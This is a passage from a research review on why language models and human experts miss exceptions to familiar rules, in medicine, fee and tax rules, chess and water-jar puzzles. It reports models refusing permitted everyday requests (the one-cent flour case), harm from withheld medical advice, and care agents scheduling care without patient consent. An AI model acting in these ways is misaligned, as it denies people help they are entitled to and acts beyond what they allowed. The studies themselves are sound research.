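If the model chooses metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 22, it may not know the contraindication, or it may know it and not apply it. To find out which, the tester can ask for the rule in a separate conversation, without describing a patient. "When should a doctor avoid metformin?" is a better question than "Is metformin safe at an eGFR of 22?", which reveals that kidney function matters. The tester then runs the case alone, and again with the rule in the prompt.

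| Rule, without a patient | Case alone | Case with the rule supplied | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model doesn't know the exception |
| Right | Wrong | Right | It knows the exception but doesn't apply it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It misreads the case, or keeps to the usual answer regardless |

The tester should also ask what the patient's eGFR is and whether it is below 30, which would expose a misreading.

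Supplying a single line about kidneys gives the model a partial hint about where to look, so it is fairer to supply the drug's full list of contraindications. But the amount of text can change the result. *RxSafeBench* supplied no guideline, while *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) gave models one, either whole or as an excerpt. For a patient with suspected late Lyme disease, the model with the excerpt ordered only the antibody test that the guideline allows after four weeks of symptoms. With the whole guideline, it also ordered a test that the guideline excludes at that stage. The paper describes a class of errors in which models let prominent features of the patient's story override a limit in the supplied guideline.

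Some failures occur because the model doesn't know the contraindication. *LABEL* (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,800 facts about drugs and diseases. Accuracy on what a drug treats rose by 18.3 points from the smallest model to the largest, but accuracy on when a drug is dangerous rose by only 5.0 points. When a passage stated the contraindication, the models used it as well as they used a stated benefit. *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) found that Qwen models often classify a drug as a treatment for a disease when they don't know that it is contraindicated.

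Other studies suggest that models often fail to use knowledge they have. *Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks in Patent Understanding* (2025) had models classify patents, then write clarifying questions and answer them themselves. If a model improves after answering its own questions, it already had the knowledge, and most errors were of this kind. *KLEAR* (2026) tested models on Korean questions that required the same knowledge but took increasing work to answer. Among the errors of three Korean models, the share due to failures in applying knowledge rose from 37% to 77%. Even when given the knowledge needed for the most demanding questions, eight models scored only 63% to 94%.

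These studies tested different models on different subjects, so their results don't conflict, and neither result necessarily holds for a given exception. A leading model would probably give metformin's kidney limit when asked, because the limit is so well known, but a rarer contraindication might be missing from the model altogether.

A model can write out a rule and break it in the same answer. The poker-playing agents in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) estimated their chance of winning, restated a rule for when to fold, call or raise, and then acted against it in 13.9% of decisions. In 217 of these 218 cases, the rule required a raise and the agent took a more cautious action. Mistakes in comparing numbers would have gone in both directions. Telling the agents to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate to 6.8%.

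The same check works for metformin. A model that often prescribes the drug to new patients with an eGFR of 28 but almost never withholds it at an eGFR of 48 leans towards the usual answer.

Models can also break rules they have read. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arranged care on behalf of simulated patients, and in 76% of runs they opened the instructions on when they needed consent. They still often broke them, for example by scheduling care without the patient's permission. In seven difficult scenarios, 52 runs achieved everything the patient needed, but all of them broke a rule. Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the agents weren't breaking rules to save effort. These results are observational, so they can't show whether reading the instructions helped.

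### Harmful and missing advice in medical consultations

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured harmful advice on 100 more realistic cases, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The main results cover 20 models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources, tested until June 2026. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

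More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, meaning that the system left out something the patient needed. Some of these omissions may be missed contraindications, which can count as either omissions or harmful recommendations depending on the patient. Starting metformin at an eGFR of 22 is a harmful recommendation, but failing to stop it in a patient who already takes it is an omission. The published split therefore doesn't show how many severe errors came from a missed exception.

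Some omissions may also result from strict scoring. Wu and colleagues note that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may not expect from a written consultation.

The test includes 1,000 variants of its cases. A language model suggested 20 edits to each case, and specialists picked ten that would not change the right recommendation. Every system did worse on these variants. The test has no variants in which the right recommendation changes. Some of the edits the specialists did not pick may have changed it, and a tester could use those to make altered cases.

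Caution can cause omissions too. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models for harm from withheld advice and harm from wrong advice, and predicted that the models with the most safety training would do more harm by withholding advice than by giving wrong advice. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for withheld advice and 0.09 for wrong advice. Claude Opus, one of the six models, graded the answers and received the lowest score for withheld advice, so a human check of the ranking would be useful.

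Sometimes the default answer is the guideline itself, and following it is wrong for a particular patient. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) describes a prescribing cascade, in which doctors treat one drug's side effects with another drug. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for physicians, followed the guidelines and raised the dose of furosemide, a drug that removes fluid, when the right step was to lower it. This is a single example, chosen to support the paper's argument.

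### Baggage fees, tax and immigration

A model's lack of knowledge matters less when the prompt contains all the rules. For *RuleArena*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) wrote 816 problems about airline baggage fees, American income tax and the rules for trading and signing basketball players, and gave six models from 2024 the rules along with each problem.

One airline rule says that if a bag is both too heavy and too large, only the higher of the two surcharges applies. A 98-pound bag measuring 64 inches should cost an extra $200 for its weight. In a published error, the model added the $30 for size and charged $230. In another error, the model chose the wrong exception. Basketball teams have a limit on total salaries, but several exceptions let them sign a player anyway. A team just under the limit may use an exception worth about $8 million, but the model used one worth $12.8 million that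 the rules reserve for teams over the limit.

Zhou and colleagues found that most of the rules models overlooked most often apply only under certain conditions. This fits the idea that models apply the default and miss the exceptions, though the ranking may exaggerate the pattern. If a rule is relevant to few problems, as a conditional rule may be, its score is noisier. Such rules would tend to appear at both the bottom and the top of the list even if models overlooked all rules equally often. Comparing the average for all conditional rules with the average for all unconditional rules would give better evidence.

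A single missed rule usually makes the final number wrong. On the hardest tax problems, o1-preview applied 98% of the relevant rules but got only 19% of the answers right, partly because it also applied some rules incorrectly. Final accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how often a model misses an exception.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tax and airline problems from earlier tests, along with new immigration appeals and questions on state housing law. The models either answered directly or wrote a program that a logic solver ran. On the hardest tax calculations, o3 scored highest, at 44%. On the hardest baggage problems, adding worked examples to the prompt raised o3's score from 19% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 6% to 86%. The rules were the same with and without the examples, so the models had lacked an example of how to apply them or how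 to write the program.

On the yes-or-no housing questions, all eight models scored worse than chance. They scored 17 to 32 when answering directly, while guessing would score roughly 50, so they must have given the opposite of the marked answer most of the time. They may have followed a general idea of housing law that the state's statute overrides. But Dou and colleagues selected the hard questions with an automatic filter, and if it kept those that models had failed, the selection alone would produce low scores. Some marked answers may also be wrong, although people checked the selection.

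GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all failed some housing questions on every attempt, and in more than 93% of these cases the cause was a wrong rule. That category covers any wrong statute or subsection, so missed exceptions may account for a smaller share.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compared language models with a program that executes a medical guideline's rules exactly. Given the same patient data, the program was more reliable, and further reasoning did not always help the models.

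### Refusing an exception that people would grant

The opposite error is to enforce a limit that most people would relax. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 13 models and 303 Americans ten everyday scenarios, each with a policy and six versions of a request to break it. In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake but has said not to pay more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. Among the people, 92% would buy the flour, while the models almost always refused.

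People also considered the size of the violation. Most (60%) would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 91% would refuse one 15 miles outside it. The models mostly refused both. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and request. The Gemini models were the most flexible, but still did so in 48.

Whether it is an error to apply a limit strictly depends on the rule. A friend who sets a limit of $10 probably doesn't mind a cent. But 79% of the people would also have approved welfare benefits for a family earning one dollar more than the income limit, and an official who did that might be breaking the law. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policies more strictly than the public does. Their prompts also asked for a yes or a no, whereas a sensible shopper might call the friend to ask.

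A model can overlook a contraindication, or refuse to buy flour that is one cent over a friend's limit, because it applies the most obvious rule without regard to the details. The metformin exception is written down, so testers can check for it, but a model has to infer the one-cent exception from the purpose of the limit. GPT-4o noticed that the difference was only a cent and still refused, on the grounds that buying the flour would not respect the friend's wishes.

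*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives a more favourable picture. It discusses cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict, such as wearing spotless shoes in a flat that bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Earlier studies found very high correlations between people's and models' judgments in such cases. This is compatible with the flour result, because a model that was much stricter than people by the same amount in every case would still correlate perfectly with them. Judging whether somebody broke a rule is also a different task from deciding whether to break it.

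Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step narrowed the average gap between its refusal rate and people's only from 45 to 41 points. DiSorbo and colleagues got a larger improvement by training GPT-4o on 50 people's explanations of their decisions in one scenario, which narrowed the gap from 43 points to 16 in that scenario and to 24 in others. Future work could test whether such training also makes a model more likely to start metformin at an eGFR of 28.

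## The same error in human experts, and how models compare

Psychologists studied this error in people decades before anyone built a language model.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published an experiment with imaginary water jars. Each problem gives the capacities of three jars, A, B and C, and asks how to measure out an exact amount. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. People first solved five problems with this method and were then given problems like the last two in the table.

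| Jars A, B and C | Target | Result of the practised method | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C = 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C = 25 |

The problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 looks the same as the others, but the practised method leaves 42 units instead of 25, so it matches an altered case. The problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 does not, because the practised method is clumsy but still right.

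*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) summarises the results. Over 80% of the participants missed the shorter method when both methods worked. When only the shorter one worked, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that had not done the practice problems. The altered problem was therefore easy, and the practice caused nearly all of the failures.

Nobody can remove the textbook cases from a trained model in this way. The nearest equivalent is to put the altered facts into an unfamiliar setting, as Malek and colleagues did when they replaced chameleons with football fans.

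In the jar problem, anyone can see that the old method gives 42 instead of the required 25, so people who fail don't usually hand in the old answer. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports that many said the problem had no solution. When paired cases are scored, that response would count as another kind of error, not as a remembered answer. A doctor who reads a vignette and diagnoses appendicitis in a man without an appendix sees no such mismatch.

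*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on mathematics problems and found that they took several steps where people need one. The paper describes this as a sign of a mental set, another name for the Einstellung effect. But this is the harmless kind of error, a longer route to the right answer, as with the jars of 23, 49 and 3. Models may also write out extra steps simply because doing so makes them more accurate.

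### Chess masters and a familiar checkmate

Luchins's volunteers had practised their method for a few minutes, but strong chess players have known the "smothered mate" since childhood. In it, a player gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto its king's only escape square.

In *Inflexibility of experts*, 34 strong chess players looked for the shortest win in a position where smothered mate takes five moves and a less familiar line takes three. Those who missed the three-move win then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

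| Players | Number | Found the three-move win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

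With the familiar mate on the board, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without it, though Masters are three standard deviations higher in skill. Twelve strong players who had seen both solutions did not expect this, and guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

Every player, including the grandmasters, noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something better. Those who failed to find it searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically 7 to 10 seconds, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the difference. The same three researchers recorded players' eye movements for *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008). Players who said they were looking for alternatives kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar solution.

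Smothered mate still wins on the first board, just as the familiar method still works for the jars of 23, 49 and 3. The second board, with the bishop moved, is closer to an altered professional question. Every expert who saw it solved it, with Candidate Masters taking two minutes on average. It may have helped that all of these experts had just been studying nearly the same position.

Sheridan and Reingold tested the distinction with 17 chess experts and 17 club players. In one position the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. In three other positions it was a blunder, and all of the experts and most of the club players avoided it. In those positions, both groups gradually stopped looking at that part of the board.

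The experts made no errors from memory in 51 attempts, but 17 people are a small sample. If each player counts once, the 95% interval for the share who would ever make such an error runs from 0% to 18%.

These results suggest that strong players mostly settle for a familiar answer when it is good enough and reject it when it is wrong. This may not hold for other professions, because chess players can check a move by working out the replies. A false checkmate fails within a move or two, while a wrong diagnosis can look right for days.

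### Premature closure in physicians

The best-known evidence on physicians comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), a review of 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were harmed, including 33 who died. Reviewers studied the records and interviewed the doctors where possible. They judged that nobody was at fault in seven cases, and in the rest they found an average of about six contributing factors. Faults in thinking contributed to 74% of the errors. The most common was premature closure, which means no longer considering alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

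Since all 100 cases were diagnostic errors, the review can't show how often physicians settle on a diagnosis too early. The reviewers also knew that each diagnosis was wrong, and knowing the outcome makes an early decision look hasty.

One case from the review closely resembles an altered case. A patient had a high white blood cell count, which usually suggests infection, and the doctors diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But the count had been stable, and the patient had a bone marrow disorder that explained it. The reviewers classified the mistake as faulty reasoning because the doctors had given the count too much weight.

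Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) question that label in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*. Doctors who don't know that the disorder can look like this have no reason to discount the high count, so a gap in knowledge could produce the same mistake. They note that the review attributed only about 3% of the errors it examined to a lack of knowledge, and argue that such reviews show what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning but not why.

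The dispute is still open. Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, stress the role of bias. They analysed 30 real emergency cases in depth because they think experiments distort the setting in which doctors decide. Like the 2005 review, their analysis has the weakness of starting from known failures.

Experiments avoid hindsight by inducing the error. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 internal medicine residents (doctors in training) diagnosed new cases that resembled ones they had recently seen but had a different cause. The error is called availability bias because the wrong diagnosis comes to mind easily. A single earlier case made second-year residents more likely to repeat its diagnosis wrongly, according to Health Imaging's report on the *JAMA* study.

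Reading about a disease can have the same effect. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and diagnosed patients six hours later. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled that disease and 0.70 on similar cases for which they had not read the entry.

The effect is not reliable, though. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports a larger experiment with 117 residents that used the same method and found no significant bias.

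In the 2020 experiment, 62 residents first judged suggested diagnoses for some cases, then diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled diseases from the first part. Finally, the residents saw 24 findings for each disease, one at a time, and had two seconds to say whether each belonged to it. Mamede and colleagues split the group in half by how well they knew the findings that separate look-alike diseases.

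On the four cases meant to mislead them, the less knowledgeable half of the residents gave the misleading diagnosis 0.97 times on average, and the more knowledgeable half gave it 0.35 times. The two halves had about the same experience and took equally long. But the earlier cases had little effect on the group as a whole (0.66 misleading diagnoses, versus 0.56 on cases without that preparation). The increase in the less knowledgeable half, from 0.61 to 0.97, just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The experiment is therefore better evidence that knowledge helps than that the earlier cases misled anyone.

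Knowledge wasn't randomly assigned in that study, so the better-informed residents may have differed in other ways. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, by Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, addressed this problem by randomly assigning 91 Brazilian residents to training that compared look-alike diseases causing either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. Residents without the relevant training were twice as likely to repeat a recent diagnosis wrongly. A misleading case therefore seems to do most harm to doctors who don't know what would contradict it.

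### Premature closure in 21 models

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) report what they see as premature closure in models. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 unaltered teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model first selects all the diseases worth considering (the differential diagnosis), then chooses tests, names the final diagnosis and plans the treatment.

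According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper makes a weaker claim, that their failure rates on the differential were often above 80%.

An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct disease and no others. If a question had eight options and a model judged each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole list right only 17% of the time. Average accuracy was about 21 points lower for the differential diagnosis than for the final diagnosis, which is a real weakness but far less dramatic than the difference in failure rates.

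Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single" answers, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rates can't show this, because a model fails whether it lists too many diseases or too few. Counting the missing and surplus diseases separately would settle whether models narrow their answers too early. The study also included no clinicians, and Rao and colleagues say they didn't design it to compare models with people. Clinicians don't always keep the possibilities open, since premature closure was the most common fault in the 2005 review of physicians' errors.

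The paper's overall score is based on a radar chart of a model's accuracy in five categories. The score is the area of the plotted shape as a share of the maximum. Because area grows with the square of the accuracy, a model with 90% accuracy in every category scores 0.81. This largely explains why the scores, from 0.64 to 0.78, look lower and more spread out than the average accuracies, from 81% to 90%. The two measures rank the models almost identically.

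The models were tested with any optional reasoning setting off, and they may have trained on the cases, which are public. More importantly, these are textbook cases, so a model that settles early on the classic diagnosis will usually be right, and the study can't measure how often early commitment leads to a wrong diagnosis. The step-by-step format would work well for altered cases, though. A tester could keep the opening of a case, change a late test result so that it points to another disease, and see whether the model gives up its first diagnosis.

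*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* examined the written reasoning of 17 models and found such faults in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models, including Claude Opus 4.5, to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The 8.8% is a share of all evaluations, right and wrong, while the 74% in the 2005 review is a share of known errors, so the two figures don't show that models think more clearly than doctors.

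### What triggers the error

The experiments on people mostly induce the error with something recent, such as five jar problems, a similar patient or a Wikipedia entry. Only the chess studies rely on long familiarity. In nearly all tests of models, each question starts a new conversation, so the model can draw only on what it learned in training. The chess studies are therefore a better comparison for most altered cases than the studies of residents.

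Earlier text in the same conversation can also act as recent experience for a model. MATH-Perturb showed o1-mini the original problem and its solution before the hard version, a setup much like that of Luchins's volunteers, and found no clear net effect on its score. A medical version of this test would show a model a patient with one disease and then a patient with a disease that looks similar. The result would matter in practice because a doctor may ask about several patients in one conversation.

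Pressure also makes people more rigid. Luchins told a class of schoolchildren that the jar test was timed and would affect their grades, and only 3 of the 98 solved the altered problem.

Handler and colleagues found that when a health question lacked essential information but mentioned nothing alarming, five models answered too readily 73% to 96% of the time. When the question described an urgent problem, the rate was 5% to 36%. The models seem to respond more to signs of danger than to missing information. This suggests testing altered cases with both alarming and harmless-looking changes that affect the correct answer, since a model may notice "coughing up blood" but miss "had his appendix out".

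### Whether expertise protects

Stronger players clearly did better in the smothered-mate experiment, where the odds of finding the shorter win fell by a factor of almost four for every 100-point drop in chess rating. All six grandmasters who took part found it, but with so few players, the 95% interval for their success rate starts at 61%. Experts and club players did equally badly on Sheridan and Reingold's position with a good familiar move, but most of those experts were below grandmaster level, so the two results are compatible.

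The evidence from medicine is less consistent. In the 2010 study, the second-year residents showed the bias, and the study suggested that experienced doctors might be even more prone to it because they rely more on quick recognition. AuntMinnieEurope ran this suggestion under the headline *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, but the study included no experienced doctors. In the 2020 study, residents with equal experience differed in how prone they were to the bias, depending on what they knew about specific diseases. Years of practice may strengthen the bias, but doctors can overcome it if they know which findings distinguish one disease from another.

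This distinction could help settle whether stronger models fall back on textbook answers more often, as Chen and colleagues argue. Nobody seems to have tested whether their models could identify the findings that separate the two diseases in each pair, although the 24-finding test from the 2020 study would be easy to give to a model. If models pass that test and still repeat the original diagnosis, missing knowledge is not a good explanation for the error.

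### Whether a prompt to reconsider helps

After Luchins warned people "Don't be blind", over half of them used the shortest method on the remaining problems. Some children, however, took the warning as just more words to remember. In a later paper quoted by Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and his wife Edith wrote that attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had mostly failed.

More time doesn't necessarily help either. The chess players who missed the shorter win had looked for it, but their eyes kept returning to the familiar solution. The residents in the 2020 study spent about four seconds longer on the misleading cases, and those with less knowledge still made more errors.

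A structured review seems to work better. In the 2010 study, systematically re-examining each case's findings improved the residents' accuracy in both years. This may work because it makes doctors look at the findings that their first idea leaves out. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Stephen Pauker and John Wong objected that reflection takes time, and that doctors don't know when a useful shortcut has turned into a bias. The objection about time matters less for a model, which can review every case quickly, but a review can also lead it to abandon a right answer.

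Handler and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged models to abstain when unsure. On MedQA questions without a correct option, the average share that models answered anyway fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but it also got fewer unaltered questions right. The other four models' accuracy on unaltered questions fell by only one percentage point on average.

This prompt lets a model abstain, whereas the residents re-examined each finding. Abstaining is right when no option is correct, but most altered cases have a new correct answer, so a model that abstains has avoided the remembered answer without solving the case. A fair comparison would have models re-examine each finding too, and count correct new answers separately from refusals.

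### Comparisons on the same cases

Physicians and models have both answered the mARC questions, but those questions have no control cases. None of the studies above gave people and models the same pairs of textbook and altered cases, and nobody seems to have tested models on the look-alike patients from the residents' experiments. We also don't know whether reflection helps doctors and models equally on the same patients. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether models are more or less prone to this error than professionals.

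A trap rate is harder to measure for physicians than for models. A model can answer the original and altered questions in separate conversations and carry nothing over. Physicians remember the original, which could lead them to repeat its diagnosis, as with the water jars. They could also notice the edit more easily because the two vignettes are almost identical.

A tester could instead randomly give each physician only one member of each pair. Suppose physicians solve 80% of the control cases and repeat the original diagnosis on 20% of the altered cases. Dividing 20 by 80 gives an estimated trap rate of 25%, assuming the physicians who repeated the diagnosis would also have solved the control case. The tester should calculate the models' rates the same way.

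Twenty physicians each answering 15 altered cases would give such a study nearly the sample size needed to compare two models, though it would need somewhat more because each physician's answers are correlated with one another. The physicians should have as much time as they would take with a real patient, which those who took the mARC test did not have.

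## Whether frequent cases in the training data explain the error

Researchers tend to look for the cause of the error in a model's training text. They suspect that the more often a case appears there with its answer, the more often the model will repeat that answer after an edit has made it wrong.

A test of whether frequency explains the error has to compare cases that are otherwise alike. If the more frequent case also has the subtler edit, or if the model knows less about the condition that becomes its right answer, that difference could explain a higher trap rate.

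### How next-word prediction could cause the error

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. A model trained on next-word prediction, also called autoregression, has to find the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output for which P(input | output) × P(output) is largest. The second factor, how common the output is in general, shouldn't matter for a question with a single right answer, because the first factor is zero for every wrong answer. But a model learns these probabilities imperfectly, so its estimate of the first factor can be slightly above zero for a wrong answer, and a common wrong answer can then score higher than a rare right one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models are trained to solve a problem of this form, not that they carry out this calculation.

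The appendicitis case shows how this could produce a remembered answer. Let c be the familiar part of the vignette and d the decisive fact, that surgeons removed the caecum and the whole appendix. Let A be the answer "appendicitis" and M the answer "Meckel's diverticulitis". Then

P(A | c, d) / P(M | c, d) = [P(A | c) / P(M | c)] × [P(d | A, c) / P(d | M, c)].

The left side is the odds of appendicitis against Meckel's after the model has read the whole case. The first ratio on the right reflects how often the training text pairs the familiar picture with each answer, and the second reflects how well the decisive fact fits each answer. The second ratio should be zero, because nobody without an appendix gets appendicitis. But a model that has rarely read about such patients may treat the fact as only 50 or 5,000 times more likely with Meckel's.

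The table shows the probability that the model would then give to appendicitis. The figures are invented, and in this example every training text gives either appendicitis or Meckel's as the answer.

| Share of similar training texts with the answer "appendicitis" | Fact rules out appendicitis | Fact 5,000 times likelier with Meckel's | Fact 50 times likelier with Meckel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.2% | 15% |
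| 99% | 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 17% | 95% |

In the last column, the model switches from the right answer to the textbook one as the textbook case becomes more frequent, although the weight it gives the decisive fact stays the same. In the second column, frequency makes no difference. The hypothesis therefore holds only when the textbook answer is dominant and the model gives too little weight to the change.

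The calculation also depends on the share of texts about each disease, not their number, so the odds would stay the same if the texts about both diseases doubled. With more texts, though, the model might learn more about what rules out appendicitis and make fewer errors. Famous cases probably attract more discussion of their exceptions, so frequency could either increase or reduce errors.

When the altered detail does not settle the diagnosis, as with the old clot in the MedEinst case, some of the pull toward the textbook answer is correct, because a physician would also consider how common the two diseases are. But training text may be a poor guide to how common a disease is. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) estimated that 12 documents in Dolma, a public collection of training text, use "AVSS" to mean "afebrile, vital signs stable", although the abbreviation occurs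 10,766 times in a set of hospital discharge notes. For "GBM", meaning glioblastoma (a brain tumour), they estimated 204,479 documents, compared with 1,824 occurrences in the notes.

### Frequency and accuracy on ordinary questions

Companies rarely publish their training text, so most researchers who want to count what appears in it use open models trained on public collections. One such collection is the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of mostly English documents.

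In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and gave models simple arithmetic problems. After seeing two solved examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, got 36% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the tenth of problems with the most frequent first numbers than on the tenth with the rarest. The researchers make no causal claim. An obvious alternative explanation is that round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply by.

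Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) came closer to showing cause in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. They then retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, and it did significantly worse on the questions that had lost many documents. People who could read the background text did best on questions with few relevant documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

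This shows that frequency helps a model learn an answer. A model must know an answer before it can fall back on it, so the result supports part of the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the model keeps giving the answer when the question changes. Frequency also affects scoring. Models solve more of the frequent cases, so a simple count of remembered answers would be higher for those cases even if models were equally likely to fall back on any answer they knew. The trap rate avoids this problem.

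The experiments in *Embers of Autoregression* are closer to altered cases, because the rules stay simple while the right answer becomes improbable. GPT-4 decoded sentences in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. In a published counting example, it answered 30 for a list of 29 letters. The number 30 is more common in text than 29.

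GPT-4's errors on rare tasks don't always reproduce the common answer, though. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. The Celsius conversion would have given 622.4. As with the hard versions in MATH-Perturb, the model did worse on the unfamiliar calculation without repeating the familiar result.

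Reasoning training weakens these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to the reasoning model o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher still rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But it did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order. It did worse on the rare version of the sorting task when every word in the list began with i, which makes sorting harder. On some tasks, o1-preview also wrote much more reasoning for the rare version, though it was almost always right on both. A tester who looks only at accuracy could therefore miss a frequency effect that appears in harder cases.

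### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a basic condition in each of 11 tasks. Models added numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, for example, or judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and three other models of the time did consistently worse under the changed conditions, though usually better than chance. In the arithmetic task, all four did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but much rarer in text.

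Base 10 is equally common in the training data whichever base replaces it, so differences in performance between the other bases must come from those bases themselves. A model may get an altered case wrong because the old answer is frequent or because the new one is rare, and this experiment is evidence only for the second explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the original tasks mostly did better on the changed ones, which fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' claim about stronger models.

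Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, varied the frequency of the original answer. For example, they told models that the capital of Poland is London, asked for the capital of Poland, and recorded whether the model answered "London" or "Warsaw". They paired each of 248 countries and territories with every other capital, which made 62,992 prompts. The models included the Pythia family, which was trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each country appears there. Models gave the real capital more often for countries that appear more frequently. As model size increased, they also gave it more often, first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones.

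A second result is harder to explain by a preference for common words. Models adopted a false capital less often the more frequent its name was, so they accepted Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more readily than Beijing. Perhaps models have strong associations with well-known cities, so a prompt that makes Beijing the capital of Poland contradicts what they have learned about both Beijing and Poland.

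The capitals experiment also differs from professional cases. Its prompt about Poland is false, so a model that answers "Warsaw" is right about the world, whereas an altered vignette is true of its patient. The fact that most people have an appendix is compatible with one man not having one, so a model can use both facts. Models may resist false statements and neglect true exceptions because of the same tendency, but the capitals experiment can't show that they do.

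In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models from four families. Seventeen of them clearly kept the real capital more often for frequently mentioned countries. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such pattern. Qwen3's developers report training it on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times Pythia's total. With that much text, a model may learn even rarely mentioned countries so well that frequency no longer matters. But the frequency counts are also less certain than in the original study, because Fouilhé and colleagues estimated them from general web, news and Wikipedia text, not from each model's own training data.

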